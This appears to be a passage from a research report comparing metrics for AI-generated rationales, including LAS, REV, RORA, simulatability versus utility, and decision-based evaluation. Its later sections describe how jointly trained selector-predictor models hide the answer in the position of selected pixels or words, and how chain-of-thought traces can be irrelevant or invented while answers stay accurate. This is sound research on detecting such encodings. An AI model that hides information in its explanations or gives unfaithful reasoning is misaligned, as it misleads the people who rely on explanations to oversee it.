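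Giving the groups equal weight makes LAS unstable when one of them is small. In the example above, each non-leaking item counts nine times as much as each leaking one. If one more of the 10 non-leaking explanations corrected the reader's prediction, the raw gain would rise from 0.17 to 0.18, but LAS would double from 0.05 to 0.10. This instability probably explains some of the wide margins of error in the e-SNLI results. The two systems that wrote explanations to fit a given answer scored 4.3 and 6.7 points, with 95% confidence intervals of more than 4 points either way. The two that explained without seeing an answer had intervals of less than 2 points either way.

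If every explanation leaks, there is no non-leaking group to average and LAS is undefined. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) pointed this out in *Evaluating Explanations* and added that the score can be misleadingly high if all but one of the explanations leak. Suppose that 100 explanations state the answer outright, with an average gain of 0.40, and one does not. The score for the whole set then depends heavily on that one explanation. LAS is 0.70 if it corrects the reader's prediction, 0.20 if it makes no difference and −0.30 if it makes a correct prediction wrong.

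The sorting is also imperfect. Hase and colleagues checked it by taking the reader's place themselves for 600 items. T5 had classed 214 of these as non-leaking, but the researchers could predict the answer from the explanation alone in 87 of them. About 40% of the supposedly clean group therefore leaked to a human reader. (Splitting the explanations more finely would not have changed much. When the team replaced the two groups with up to 100 levels of leakage, scores typically moved by less than a point.)

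The most basic weakness of LAS is that it adjusts for leakage by changing how much the leaking group counts, but doesn't correct for leakage inside the group. When a reader copies the answer from a leaking explanation, LAS still credits that explanation with a gain. Jiang and colleagues tested this on ECQA. The human explanations had a LAS score of 0.365, while explanations consisting only of a sentence that named the answer scored higher, at 0.506.

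### Comparing with a vacuous rationale

Another approach is to assume that the reader already has the answer and measure what the rationale adds. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) does this by comparing each rationale with a vacuous one, which a language model writes from the question and the answer. For the question of where mushrooms can be kept fresh, the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." For a pair of sentences from e-SNLI, it is "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach."

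Their score is based on *conditional V-information*, which is defined using *surprisal*. If a reader assigns probability *p* to the correct answer, the surprisal of that answer is −log₂ *p* bits. It is 0 bits if the reader was certain, 1 bit if *p* was one half, and 2 bits if *p* was one quarter. Averaged over many questions, surprisal measures how uncertain the reader is about the answers. The information in a text is how much it lowers this average.

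In classical information theory, the reader is ideal. It knows the true probabilities and has unlimited computing power, so a rationale in a difficult code is just as informative as the same rationale in plain English. This is a poor model of any reader that an experimenter could use, and the true probabilities are unknown anyway. *V-information* replaces the ideal reader with a family of models, called V, such as all the models that an experimenter could get by fine-tuning T5. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprisal that any model in the family can reach:

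*H(label | text) = lowest average of −log₂ P(label | text) among models in V*

The word *conditional* means that the reader already has some other text, and the measure counts only what the rationale adds to it. If that other text is B, then:

*conditional V-information = H(label | B) − H(label | rationale and B)*

When B is the question, this is essentially the utility in bits from the previous section, measured with the best readers in the family. Chen and colleagues' innovation is to make B the vacuous rationale. They fine-tune one copy of T5 to predict the answer from the vacuous rationale alone and another to predict it from the vacuous rationale together with the real one. For a single item, the score is:

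*REV = log₂ P(label | rationale, vacuous rationale) − log₂ P(label | vacuous rationale)*

Suppose a reader assigns "have fun" a probability of 0.4 from the hamburger question alone, and 0.8 from the vacuous sentence about eating a hamburger with friends. The vacuous sentence has a utility of 1 bit, but its REV score is 0 because adding it to itself gives the reader nothing new. If a real rationale raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, its REV score is log₂(0.9 / 0.8) ≈ 0.17 bits. A negative score means the rationale makes the answer less likely than the vacuous sentence did.

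Chen and colleagues asked crowd workers whether rationales for 230 ECQA questions justified the answer and, if so, how much information they added. The workers rated human rationales highest, followed by those from a model given the gold label, a model that answered and then explained, and a model that explained and then answered. REV gave the same order, while LAS and Wiegreffe and colleagues' rationale quality metric reversed the last two. This is encouraging, but the workers were told to look for additional information, which is what REV is meant to measure. Their ratings are good evidence that REV measures this property, but weaker evidence that it is the property to care about.

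The REV score measures how well a rationale supports an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Chen and colleagues used it to score chains of thought that two large language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, wrote for CommonsenseQA questions, taking each model's own answer as the label. The models' average scores were similar, at 0.92 and 0.99, even though GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and LaMDA only 59%. Right and wrong answers also had similar scores. Both models usually wrote reasoning that supported the answer they went on to give, whether it was right or wrong.

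Jiang and colleagues object that if the vacuous rationale used as a baseline already reveals the label, it leaves little uncertainty for even an excellent rationale to reduce. This could affect the scores on e-SNLI, where human rationales averaged 0.075, compared with 0.794 on ECQA. Chen and colleagues attribute the low e-SNLI score to the rationales, many of which follow a template such as "A implies B". But the baseline sentence about the dog in the surf practically states that the label is entailment. A low score could come from uninformative rationales, a baseline that reveals too much, or both.

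A stranger problem is that the reader model never sees the original question. It has to work out the answer from a statement such as the one about mushrooms, in which any of several words might be the answer. Restating the question would make it obvious which part of the statement is the answer. In their own ECQA test, Jiang and colleagues found that a rationale that only restated the question had a REV score of 0.436, higher than the 0.284 for human rationales. A person reading an explanation already knows the question and would learn nothing from the restatement.

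### Training the reader to ignore leaks

RORA, Jiang and colleagues' own method, gives the reader the question and tries to make it ignore the leaking parts of the rationale. They divide a rationale into a leaking part and the rest, and define the ideal score as the information that the rest adds to the question:

*S = H(label | question) − H(label | question and rationale without its leaking part)*

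It is rarely possible to cut a sentence neatly into these two parts, so the method approximates the score in three steps.

To find words that leak the answer, the experimenter trains a very simple text classifier to predict the label from rationales alone. The experimenter then measures how much each word contributes to the classifier's predictions, averages these contributions over the dataset, and marks the words whose average exceeds a threshold. The classifier is deliberately too simple to follow an argument, so a word that helps it predict the label is probably a shortcut.

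A language model rewrites the marked words once for each possible label, so each StrategyQA rationale gets one version that points to True and another that points to False. The rest of the rationale and the gold label stay the same. Every question now has a version that contains "The answer is True", even when the correct answer is False, so copying the stated answer is no better than guessing.

**Training the reader.** A T5 reader learns from all the versions together. Its training objective has a penalty for relying on anything that works differently from one version to another:

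*loss = sum over versions of [error + λ × (slope of the error)²]*

The slope measures how much the error on one version would change if all the reader's outputs were scaled slightly up or down. When it is far from zero, a different scaling would suit that version better, which suggests that the reader relies on something the versions don't share. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Finally, the experimenter gives this reader the original rationales and compares the log-probability it assigns to the gold label with the log-probability assigned by another reader trained only on the questions.

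Simply deleting the marked words can also give the answer away, because the gaps are clues. If a word is missing between "could" and "ride" in "Chuck Norris could ride a horse", it was almost certainly "not". In pilot experiments, models learned to use such clues. Rewriting the words instead produces natural sentences with no gaps.

Jiang and colleagues compared the metrics on four kinds of rationale for StrategyQA: the dataset's facts, the same facts followed by a sentence stating the answer, vacuous rationales, and the answer alone. The metrics use different scales, so only the order within each row can be compared across metrics.

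| Metric | Facts | Facts plus answer | Vacuous | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale quality (uncorrected) | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

A good correction should give the first two columns similar scores, because stating the answer doesn't change the reasons given. Both should score well above the last two. Only RORA produces this pattern. REV puts the vacuous rationales near zero, as intended, but ranks the bare answer highest and the facts lowest. LAS is undefined in two columns because every rationale in them leaks the answer, and in the other two it ranks the vacuous rationales above the facts.

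RORA leaves some of the leak in place, since the bare answer still gets about a third of the facts' score. The separation was clearer with a larger reader, DeBERTa, which scored the facts at 0.381 and the bare answer at 0.024. The three steps seem to be responsible for the separation, because without them the T5 version scored the facts at 0.121 and the bare answer at 0.673.

The leaks in this test were also unusually easy to find, because every leaking rationale used almost the same sentence. On ECQA, where the possible answers differ between questions, RORA scored vacuous rationales at 0.325, much lower than the 1.30 for ECQA's human explanations but close to the 0.398 for CoS-E's. Perhaps the CoS-E explanations are little better than vacuous, which would fit their poor reputation, or perhaps RORA missed some of the leakage in the vacuous rationales.

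The experimenter must also choose the threshold for marking words and the strength of the penalty. Jiang and colleagues found that the ranking was stable over a fairly wide range of both. But a penalty above 100 (they used 10) pushed all the scores towards zero, because the reader began to ignore useful content as well as leaks. An experimenter can see this happen with artificial rationales, because it is known in advance which should score high, but that isn't known for real ones.

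A deeper difficulty is that the same words can both leak the label and give the reason. In the hamburger sentence, "good time" nearly paraphrases "have fun" but is also the content of the reason, and inspecting the wording can't settle whether to count it as leakage. RORA counts a word as leakage when a weak classifier can use it to predict the label. That rule is workable, but a stronger or weaker classifier would draw the line somewhere else.

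Four language models wrote rationales for StrategyQA after seeing the answers, and crowd workers rated how much new information the rationales provided. The ratings put GPT-4 first, then GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Flan-T5. RORA produced the same order, as did rationale quality without a correction for leakage, while REV scored Flan-T5 highest and GPT-3.5 lowest. For single rationales, the correlation with the ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. An uncorrected score may therefore be adequate for comparing models whose rationales differ greatly in quality but leak to a similar degree. It fails when one set of rationales leaks much more than another.

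RORA also doesn't check whether a rationale is true. The crowd workers were told to ignore factual errors too, so their agreement with RORA doesn't show whether the rationales are accurate.

### Removing explanations from the test

Pruthi and colleagues avoid leakage in a different way, by never giving the reader an explanation during the test. They describe explanation as communication between a *teacher*, which is the explained model, and a *student*, which has to learn to predict the teacher's answers. One student trains on inputs and the teacher's answers. Another also gets the teacher's explanations during training. Both then predict the teacher's answers to new inputs without any explanations:

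*value of explanations = accuracy of student trained with them − accuracy of student trained without them*

They illustrate this with a university admissions committee. Future applicants can try to work out the committee's standards from past applications and decisions, and good explanations of those decisions would make this easier. A letter saying only that the university had received too many applications would not help, because applicants would learn nothing from it beyond the rejection. A leaking explanation is likewise useless, because the student already has the answer during training.

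The explanations in their main experiment were highlighted words in film reviews, which the teacher had classified as positive or negative. To test for leakage, the researchers included a trick explanation that highlighted the first 10% of the words in a positive review and the next 10% in a negative one. A reader given these highlights during the test could be right every time without reading the review.

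The students learned to direct their attention to the highlighted words. With 1,000 training reviews, a BERT student matched the teacher 91.5% of the time without explanations. Trick highlights lowered this to 82.8%, probably because they directed the student's attention to irrelevant words. Highlighting the words to which the teacher's own attention gave the most weight raised it to 93.9%. With 2,000 reviews, the corresponding figures were 92.6%, 88.3% and 95.2%.

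Pruthi and colleagues conclude that trick explanations do no better than no explanations, and most of their results support this. The exception is a weaker type of student, trained on 4,000 reviews to predict both the answers and the highlights, which improved from 71.1% to 77.4% with trick highlights and to 75.8% with random ones. The researchers don't mark the gain from trick highlights as statistically significant, and it almost disappeared with 8,000 reviews. Still, having any second task to learn might help a weak student, so random highlights seem a better baseline than no highlights.

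The design has its own drawbacks. An explanation can improve the score only if it teaches the student something that applies to other inputs. The e-SNLI remark that holding a stick implies using one's hands explains one contradiction well, but it may not help with any other pair in the dataset. The gains are also small, at least for strong students, and measuring them requires training several models for each kind of explanation.

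The results also depend partly on the student. The rankings of explanation methods had an average correlation of 0.52 across different students and ways of learning from explanations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A small human study neither supported nor refuted these automated rankings. Thirty crowd workers saw 40 reviews with the teacher's answers and highlighted words, then predicted the teacher's answers to 20 new reviews. They were right 69% of the time after seeing attention-based highlights and 75% after seeing random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Forty examples are probably too few for a person to learn much about how a classifier behaves.

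Sia and colleagues test the explained model instead of an outside reader, which could copy a leaked answer. They change the input to fit what an explanation claims, then check the model's prediction.

### Testing the metrics themselves

*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) sets out three requirements for any score that measures how consistent a rationale is with a model's answer. The score should be highest when the rationale is the answer itself. It should change when the rationale's meaning changes, but not when only the wording does. It should not depend on how good the model being explained is at its task.

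The first requirement is the reverse of Jiang and colleagues' standard, under which a bare answer should score close to nothing. The two teams are testing for different properties, and no metric can satisfy both standards. Nothing is more consistent with an answer than the answer itself, so a bare answer should get the highest score if the metric measures consistency, but a score near the bottom if it measures reasons. Chan and colleagues treat leakage as a separate issue and don't test corrections such as LAS.

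They do find a problem that affects both corrected and uncorrected scores. The usual readers are *pretrained* on large amounts of text, so they can guess many answers without help. On e-SNLI, the type of reader that Wiegreffe and colleagues used gained nothing on average from being told the explained model's answer (−1.7 points, with a standard deviation of about 8 over three runs). A reader with no pretraining gained 54.8 points.

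Pretraining also made the score depend on whether the explained model was right. Chan and colleagues used the model's answer as the rationale for every item, then compared the gains on items the model got right with the gains on items it got wrong. On e-SNLI, the gains differed by 20 points for pretrained readers trained on gold labels and by 33 for those trained on the model's answers. The difference was less than 2 points without pretraining. A likely reason is that a pretrained reader can often guess a correct answer from the question alone, so the rationale adds little, but the reader can rarely guess a model's mistakes.

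Chan and colleagues therefore recommend readers without pretraining. They also tried this with people by replacing each letter of the text with the next one in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The five participants could no longer rely on what they knew about the world and had to learn patterns from a few examples. The bare answer improved their predictions by 71.6 points, compared with 51.6 points when the text was not encoded.

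This result also shows the problem with the recommendation, which is that a model without pretraining can detect answers well but is poorly suited to judging reasons. People reading a cipher can match an encoded answer to one of the choices but can't follow an encoded argument, and the model is in a similar position. On the three-choice CoS-E, it was on average about twice as accurate with the bare answer as with the other rationales, so it meets the first requirement very well. But the hamburger sentence is useful only to a reader that knows a good time and having fun are much the same thing, and a model without pretraining lacks that knowledge.

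### What a corrected score still measures

Chan and colleagues conclude that consistency between rationale and answer is not enough to capture faithfulness, and they argue that research should move beyond scores of this kind. A bare answer is perfectly consistent with itself, yet it gives very little information about how anyone reached it.

REV and RORA partly address this argument, because they are designed to give a bare answer almost no credit. But they measure how much information the rationale adds *about the label*. Suppose one model answers the Chuck Norris question by considering whether people can ride horses, and another answers "True" because most questions beginning with "Could" in its training data had that answer. If both offer the dataset's three facts as their rationale, RORA gives them the same score, because its formula includes the question, the rationale, the gold label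 and two readers, but not the model being explained.

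## Should a rationale lead to the correct answer or to the model's own?

The score can take the explained model into account if the reader has to predict that model's answer, as in simulatability, instead of the gold label, as in utility. The two targets are the same whenever the model is right, so the scores can differ only because of the questions it gets wrong.

Suppose the explained model answers "indigestion" to the hamburger question because it associates hamburgers with greasy food, and its rationale is that greasy food upsets people's stomachs. A reader that would otherwise have chosen "have fun" switches to "indigestion". A faithful account of an error should have this effect, and the rationale gains a point of simulatability, but it loses a point of utility because it led the reader away from the gold label. If the model had instead offered the sentence about a good time, the reader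 would have stayed with "have fun" and the rationale would have lost no utility, even though that sentence doesn't support the model's answer.

Utility falls only if the reader follows the rationale. A more critical reader might notice that people don't meet their friends to get indigestion, and reject both the rationale and the answer.

### An example with 100 questions

Suppose the explained model answers 80 of 100 three-choice questions correctly. Without rationales, the reader correctly answers 65 of the 80 questions that the model gets right. On the 20 that the model gets wrong, the reader chooses the gold label 10 times, the model's wrong answer 5 times and the remaining choice 5 times. The reader therefore matches the gold label on 75 questions and the model's answer on 70.

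The reader could get one of two sets of rationales. One set would reveal the model's answer, and the reader would give that answer every time. Someone who had never seen the model's answers would write the other set from the gold labels, and the reader would give the gold label every time.

| | Matches gold label | Matches model's answer | Utility | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 75 | 70 | – | – |
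| Rationales that reveal the model's answer | 80 | 100 | +5 | +30 |
| Rationales written from the gold label | 100 | 80 | +25 | +10 |

The ranking of the two sets of rationales reverses depending on whether the reader's answers are scored against the gold label or the model's answer. On the 80 questions that the model gets right, both sets raise the reader's matches from 65 to 80, a gain of 15 on either score. On the 20 questions that the model gets wrong, the revealing rationales reduce matches with the gold label by 10 and increase matches with the model by 15, while the rationales written from the gold label increase matches with the gold label by 10 and reduce matches with the model by 5.

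The rationales written from the gold label have a simulatability of +10, although they were written without any information about the model. The model is usually right, so a rationale that points to the right answer usually points to the model's answer too. A positive simulatability score is therefore weak evidence that a rationale has anything to do with the model.

### A limit on the disagreement

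The explained model's accuracy limits how far the two scores can differ. The following derivation is original to this report and uses only the two definitions.

Let *a* be the share of questions that the model answers correctly. On each question, a rationale's gain on either score is 1, 0 or −1. On a question that the model gets right, the two targets are identical, so the two gains are too. On a question that it gets wrong, the gains can differ by at most 2. This happens when a rationale moves the reader from the model's wrong answer to the gold label, for a gain of 1 in utility and a loss of 1 in simulatability, or when it moves the reader the opposite way. The model's errors make up a share 1 − *a* of the questions, so:

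*|utility − simulatability| ≤ 2(1 − a)*

In the example, *a* is 0.8 and the limit is 40 points. The actual differences are 25 points for the revealing rationales and 15 for the others. Given this reader's initial answers, no rationales could produce a wider gap in either direction.

A similar limit applies when an experimenter uses the same reader to compare two sets of rationales for the same model's answers. If one set leads by more than 2(1 − *a*) on either score, it must also lead on the other.

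The limit can be very loose. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained T5 models to answer and explain together, and the models were right on 90.8% of e-SNLI pairs, 64.8% of the three-choice CoS-E questions and 55.6% of the five-choice ones. This gives limits of about 18, 70 and 89 points. On e-SNLI, their rationales had a utility of −0.9 points, so the limit allows simulatability to be anywhere from about −19 to +18. On CoS-E, the limits are so wide that utility barely constrains simulatability.

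The derivation of the limit assumes that the experimenter scores one set of the reader's answers against both targets, but researchers usually train the reader on their chosen target. Hase and colleagues trained theirs on the explained models' answers, and Wiegreffe and colleagues trained theirs on gold labels, so a comparison between their published scores could violate the limit. The limit also fails for scores in bits, because a single error can change the score by any number of bits.

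If a model is right 98% of the time, the two scores can differ by at most 4 points, whatever the rationales contain. Their agreement therefore can't show that either one measures faithfulness. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), sets a much stricter standard, under which a natural-language explanation is faithful if the model internally used only the argument in it to reach the prediction. Ambsdorf notes that even a correct explanation can be unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by other reasoning. Utility and simulatability both compare answers, so neither can detect this on questions the model gets right.

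### Why one team switched to gold labels

Wiegreffe and colleagues used gold labels because their model's answers degenerated under heavy noise. They added noise to the model's internal representation of each question to test whether its answers and rationales broke down at the same noise levels. With little noise, the model answered "have fun" to the hamburger question and explained, for example, that eating a hamburger with friends is fun. With more noise, it repeated fragments of the question and explained that "a hamburger is a hamburger". With even more noise, it repeated the word "indigestion". At that level, it often didn't separate its answer from its rationale, so the reader had no answer to predict.

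Wiegreffe and colleagues note in an appendix that researchers often assume simulatability can't fall below zero, because a rationale for the model's answer shouldn't make that answer harder to predict. Utility can fall below zero, and a low score may mean either that the rationales are poor or that the model answered badly and explained its bad answers well. They call this ambiguity a limitation of their metric, and hope for a version of simulatability that separates the two causes and also works when predictions are noisy.

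The floor of zero holds only if the rationale supports the model's answer. One system that Hase and colleagues tested wrote its explanations without seeing its own answer. It scored well below zero on e-SNLI because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the reader about its answer.

In the noise experiment, utility on CoS-E fell as the noise increased, then rose again. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the reader began to ignore the rationales once they were bad enough. At one noise level, the hamburger rationale still hinted at "indigestion", but at the next it didn't hint at any answer. Gibberish can therefore have higher utility than an understandable argument for a wrong answer. That ranking is reasonable for someone who wants help with the question, but not for someone who wants to know why the model got it wrong.

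The names of the two scores are easy to mix up. Wiegreffe and colleagues thank Aaron Chan in their acknowledgements for pointing out a problem, since corrected, with their use of the word "simulatability".

### Correct explanations or explanations of the model?

In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) judged explanations by whether they were correct. Their system for e-SNLI has three copies of GPT-2, each trained to argue for a different one of the three labels. Each copy writes an argument about a new pair of sentences, and another language model, RoBERTa, scores each argument alongside the pair. The system outputs the label with the highest score as its answer and the argument for that label as its explanation.

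Five annotators judged whether the explanations for the first 100 test pairs were correct. One version of the system got 91 labels right, and the annotators accepted an average of 82.4 of its explanations. Kumar and Talukdar divided 82.4 by 91 and reported 90.6% as the share of correct explanations among correctly labelled pairs. This calculation assumes that none of the accepted explanations were for wrong labels.

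They also built a comparison system in which a separate classifier chose the label from the sentence pair alone, so the ready-made argument displayed for that label could not have influenced the choice. This system still got 90 labels right, and the annotators accepted an average of 81.4 of its explanations, only one fewer than for the system that read the arguments before deciding.

Kumar and Talukdar tested faithfulness separately from correctness. They replaced each argument with one written for the same label but a different sentence pair. The system's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, which is close to guessing, so its answers depended on whether the arguments fitted the sentences. An earlier version fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. It had apparently learned to recognise the style of, say, an entailment argument, and then judged whether the pair was an entailment without using the argument's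 content. The annotators accepted an average of 80.8 of the earlier version's explanations, so the large difference between the two versions on this test barely affected the judgments of correctness.

The swap was needed to distinguish the two versions, because deleting the arguments reduced both to 33.8%. But Kumar and Talukdar had trained the better version specifically to prefer matching arguments to mismatched ones. They acknowledge that it behaves as they designed it to and may have learned other shortcuts.

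Hase and colleagues describe Kumar and Talukdar's measure as whether people can recover the gold label from the explanation alone. The annotators actually judged correctness, but either way the standard is the truth about the sentences, not the system's answer.

Hase and colleagues chose the model's answer as their target because they think a central purpose of explanation is to help others understand one's internal reasoning. They applied the same view to their human ratings, telling crowd workers to rate how well an explanation supported the chosen answer, not whether it was literally true. Even when workers would have picked another answer, "the explanation may still show you what the person was thinking", and the workers were to count this as good. The rationale about greasy food would do well under these instructions, though Kumar and Talukdar's annotators would probably have rejected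 it.

The model's answer is also easier to establish than the correct one, because people can dispute a gold label. When three members of Hase's team answered a sample of items, they agreed with the datasets' labels only 70% of the time on e-SNLI and 72% on CommonsenseQA. They cite earlier work suggesting that people's answers to such questions can be spread over several labels, with no consensus. On a disputed question, a rationale may lose utility because it leads the reader to a defensible answer that differs from the gold label.

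### When the correct answer is what matters

A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy needs to know whether the patient has the disease, and the model's prediction matters only as evidence about that. An explanation that persuades the doctor to accept a wrong prediction does harm, even if it describes the model accurately.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, develop this view into a general framework. They hold that an explanation is valuable to the extent that it improves someone's decisions, and they criticise evaluations that instead target abstract properties such as faithfulness. A researcher using the framework specifies the available actions, the possible states of the world, the prior probability of each state, and the payoff of each action in each state.

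In their medical example, the state is whether the patient has the disease. A biopsy has a payoff of 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't, and doing no biopsy has a fixed payoff ε between 0 and 1. A doctor who puts the probability of disease at *p* expects a payoff of *p* from a biopsy, so the doctor should order one when *p* is greater than ε. Suppose that ε is 0.1, and that an explanation correctly raises the doctor's estimate from 5% to 20%. The doctor now orders the biopsy, which raises the expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.2. A score based on the accuracy of the doctor's best guess wouldn't change, because "no disease" is still the more likely answer.

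Guo and colleagues define three values for an explanation:

- The *theoretic value* is the most that anyone could gain from the information about a case. It is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who has all of that information, minus the payoff of one who knows only the prior probabilities.
- The *human-complementary value* is the part of this potential gain that people's unaided decisions don't already capture.
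- The *behavioural value* is the difference that the explanation makes to people's actual payoffs, which researchers can measure by giving it to some participants at random.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the input and the model's prediction can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. The theoretic value is therefore the same for every explanation of a given decision. These explanations can help real people only because people fail to extract all the information in the input.

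If the state is the gold label, and the payoff is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the behavioural value is almost the same as utility. They differ in the baseline, because people see the model's prediction with or without the explanation. In the 100-question example, a reader that saw the model's answers and always adopted them would match the gold label on 80 questions without any rationales. Rationales that only revealed those answers would add nothing, instead of 5 points.

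The framework clearly justifies using the gold label, but it doesn't make an explanation's usefulness evidence about how the model works. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting words by their estimated importance to a classifier raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlights can't reflect how the classifier works, so some of the benefit may come from closer reading.

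They also reanalysed a study in which people judged the sentiment of book and beer reviews. None of the four types of explanation changed accuracy by more than 2 points. Most added little information beyond what people's own judgments already captured. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted the disappointing result by first testing people without explanations.

### Purposes that need a different target

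In this framework, the state can be any definite fact that the decision-maker doesn't yet know, not only the gold label. If the state is the model's own answer, and the decision-maker can't see that answer, the framework measures simulatability.

An auditor wants to know about the model, so the labels of individual items are the wrong target. In an audit experiment, Guo and colleagues trained one model on online comments that included toxic ones and another on comments without them. Qwen3-14B, a language model standing in for a human auditor, received an input and the most important features of one model's internal activity, and had to determine whether that model had trained on toxic comments. Its accuracy didn't change with one or two features and rose by 4 points with five. An ideal auditor could have learned nearly everything available from three, so Qwen3-14B missed much of the information.

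This score doesn't depend on whether the auditor could classify the comments correctly. An explanation that exposed the model's training by making its mistakes easy to predict would score well, although it might have negative utility. The experiment was possible because the researchers had trained both models and knew the right answer. Nobody has such an answer for how an ordinary model reached a particular prediction.

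Debugging is a less obvious case, because the gold labels still matter. In Guo and colleagues' version, a developer uses explanations to improve a model, and success is measured by the improved model's accuracy on a test set. A faithful explanation of an error could be especially valuable, since it might show the developer what to fix. But the ordinary utility score measures the reader's accuracy, not the repaired model's, so it would count the same explanation as harmful if it led the reader to repeat the error.

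## Can a rationale be useful but unfaithful, or faithful but useless?

A utility score depends on the question, the rationale, the reader's answers and the gold label, but not on how the model being explained reached its answer. Suppose one model answers "have fun" to the hamburger question because it connects eating with friends to having fun, and another because no other choice fits the grammar. If both give the sentence about a good time as their rationale, it has the same utility in both cases, but it can be faithful only to the first model.

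Simulatability doesn't distinguish the two models either, because both gave the same answer. Testing them on a counterfactual input might, but a utility score covers only the questions in the dataset.

The argument shows that we can't tell from a rationale's utility alone whether it is faithful, but the two may still be related in practice. A model's computation influences which rationale it writes, so models that reason well might tend to write rationales that are both accurate and useful.

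Jacovi and Goldberg make a related argument about people who use explanations to decide whether to trust a system. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A user who accepts every answer gets 80 right, but one who reverses the answers that come with highlighted punctuation gets all 100 right. The highlights help the second user even though they have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

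Users' better performance therefore shows only that explanations look more plausible when the model is right. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that their example is extreme, since the system would have to detect its own errors. But a weaker version could easily occur. If a model's explanations are vaguer when its confidence is low, readers can treat vagueness as a warning even if the stated reasons are invented.

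Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using gold labels to evaluate faithfulness. An explanation method should work as well for wrong predictions as for right ones, and gold labels bring in people's ideas about what the model should have done.

### Rationales from someone else

The simplest way to get a useful but unfaithful rationale is to ask someone who knows the answer. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiment on the three-choice CoS-E, human rationales had a utility of 21.3 points, while rationales from a T5 model that answered and explained together had a utility of −6.2. Replacing T5's rationales with the human ones would therefore raise the score by 27.5 points, even though the people who wrote them had never seen T5 or its answers.

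Correcting for leakage might shrink this gap, but the corrections don't check where a rationale came from.

### Codes hidden in a selection

One common design for extractive rationales forces the model to depend on them, which might make them seem safer. A *selector* picks out part of the input, and a *predictor* answers from that part alone. The two are usually trained together to produce accurate answers from short selections.

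A selector and predictor can earn this reward without selecting any evidence, as Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They trained such a pair to recognise handwritten digits, allowing the selector to pass on only one pixel from each image. The predictor was right 96.0% of the time. One pixel doesn't contain enough information to distinguish ten digits, but the selector had access to the whole image. It could recognise a 3 and encode that answer by selecting a pixel in a position that the predictor had learned to associate with 3.

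The researchers prove that training favours such codes under fairly ordinary conditions. If the input determines the label, there are at least as many input features as labels, and training penalises longer selections, the best possible pair selects at most one feature. The digit images have 784 pixels and only ten labels, so there are more than enough pixels to encode the label.

To detect the code, Jethani and colleagues trained an independent predictor on random selections of pixels, whose positions carried no information about the digit. Given the selector's single pixels, this predictor was right 11.4% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The score may be low partly because the predictor had trained on about half the pixels at a time rather than on single pixels. Still, it was right 86.7% of the time with selections from a method the researchers had designed to prevent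 codes.

The same problem appeared in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart. The jointly trained pairs were at least 73% accurate, but an independent predictor got only 52% to 54% right from the same selections. Two radiologists ranked the selections from four methods on 50 X-rays and put the method designed to prevent codes first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08.

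A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which evidence matters. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain, where a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector can use the troponin value to choose which image to pass on, then leave that value out of the rationale even though it affected every prediction. In artificial data with such a feature, jointly trained selectors included it between 24% and 62% of the time, although it mattered in every case.

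Retraining the predictor on the selections wouldn't reveal a code, because the new predictor could learn it too. Similarly, if the reader has trained on the explained model's own rationales, a high utility score may mean only that the reader has learned the code.

In text, a code could depend on where the selected words appear, how many there are, or whether they include commas or full stops. *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025) tested for codes using FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Each input contains a claim and a document that either supports or refutes it. Nobody can reliably tell which without reading the claim, so Holvoet penalized selectors during training for selecting any of the claim's words.

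The best of these models selected none of the claim and still got 82% of the validation examples right. An independent predictor, trained on complete inputs, got 49% right from the same words. That predictor wasn't trained on fragments, so its low accuracy alone wouldn't prove much. But a third model, trained on whole documents without their claims, got only 53% right. The selected words therefore can't have provided enough evidence for 82% accuracy, and the selector must have passed on the answer in some other way.

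Codes also seem to develop without the penalty. Models trained normally selected anywhere from 2% to 94% of the claim, depending on the random starting point. Some that selected only 2% to 4% were still about 85% accurate on the validation set. The most accurate models, however, selected most of the claim, and the independent predictor was nearly as accurate when given the same words. So training sometimes produces codes, but a given model may not use one.

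### Wrong or irrelevant reasoning that helps

Researchers often call a chain of thought a *trace*. They can rarely check a large model's traces step by step, because the text is long and in ordinary language. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore used a task whose traces a program can check. They trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, and listed the cells it considered and their estimated costs.

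One model learned from mazes with correct traces and another from mazes with no traces. A third learned from mazes with *swapped* traces, each describing a search through a different maze. This model still had to find the path through the maze in the question, so the trace was irrelevant to its task.

The models trained on correct traces solved 79.9% of new mazes, those trained without traces solved 10.0%, and those trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given. When the researchers trained and tested on mazes with loops and open spaces, the model trained on swapped traces had a larger lead, solving 89.1% compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces.

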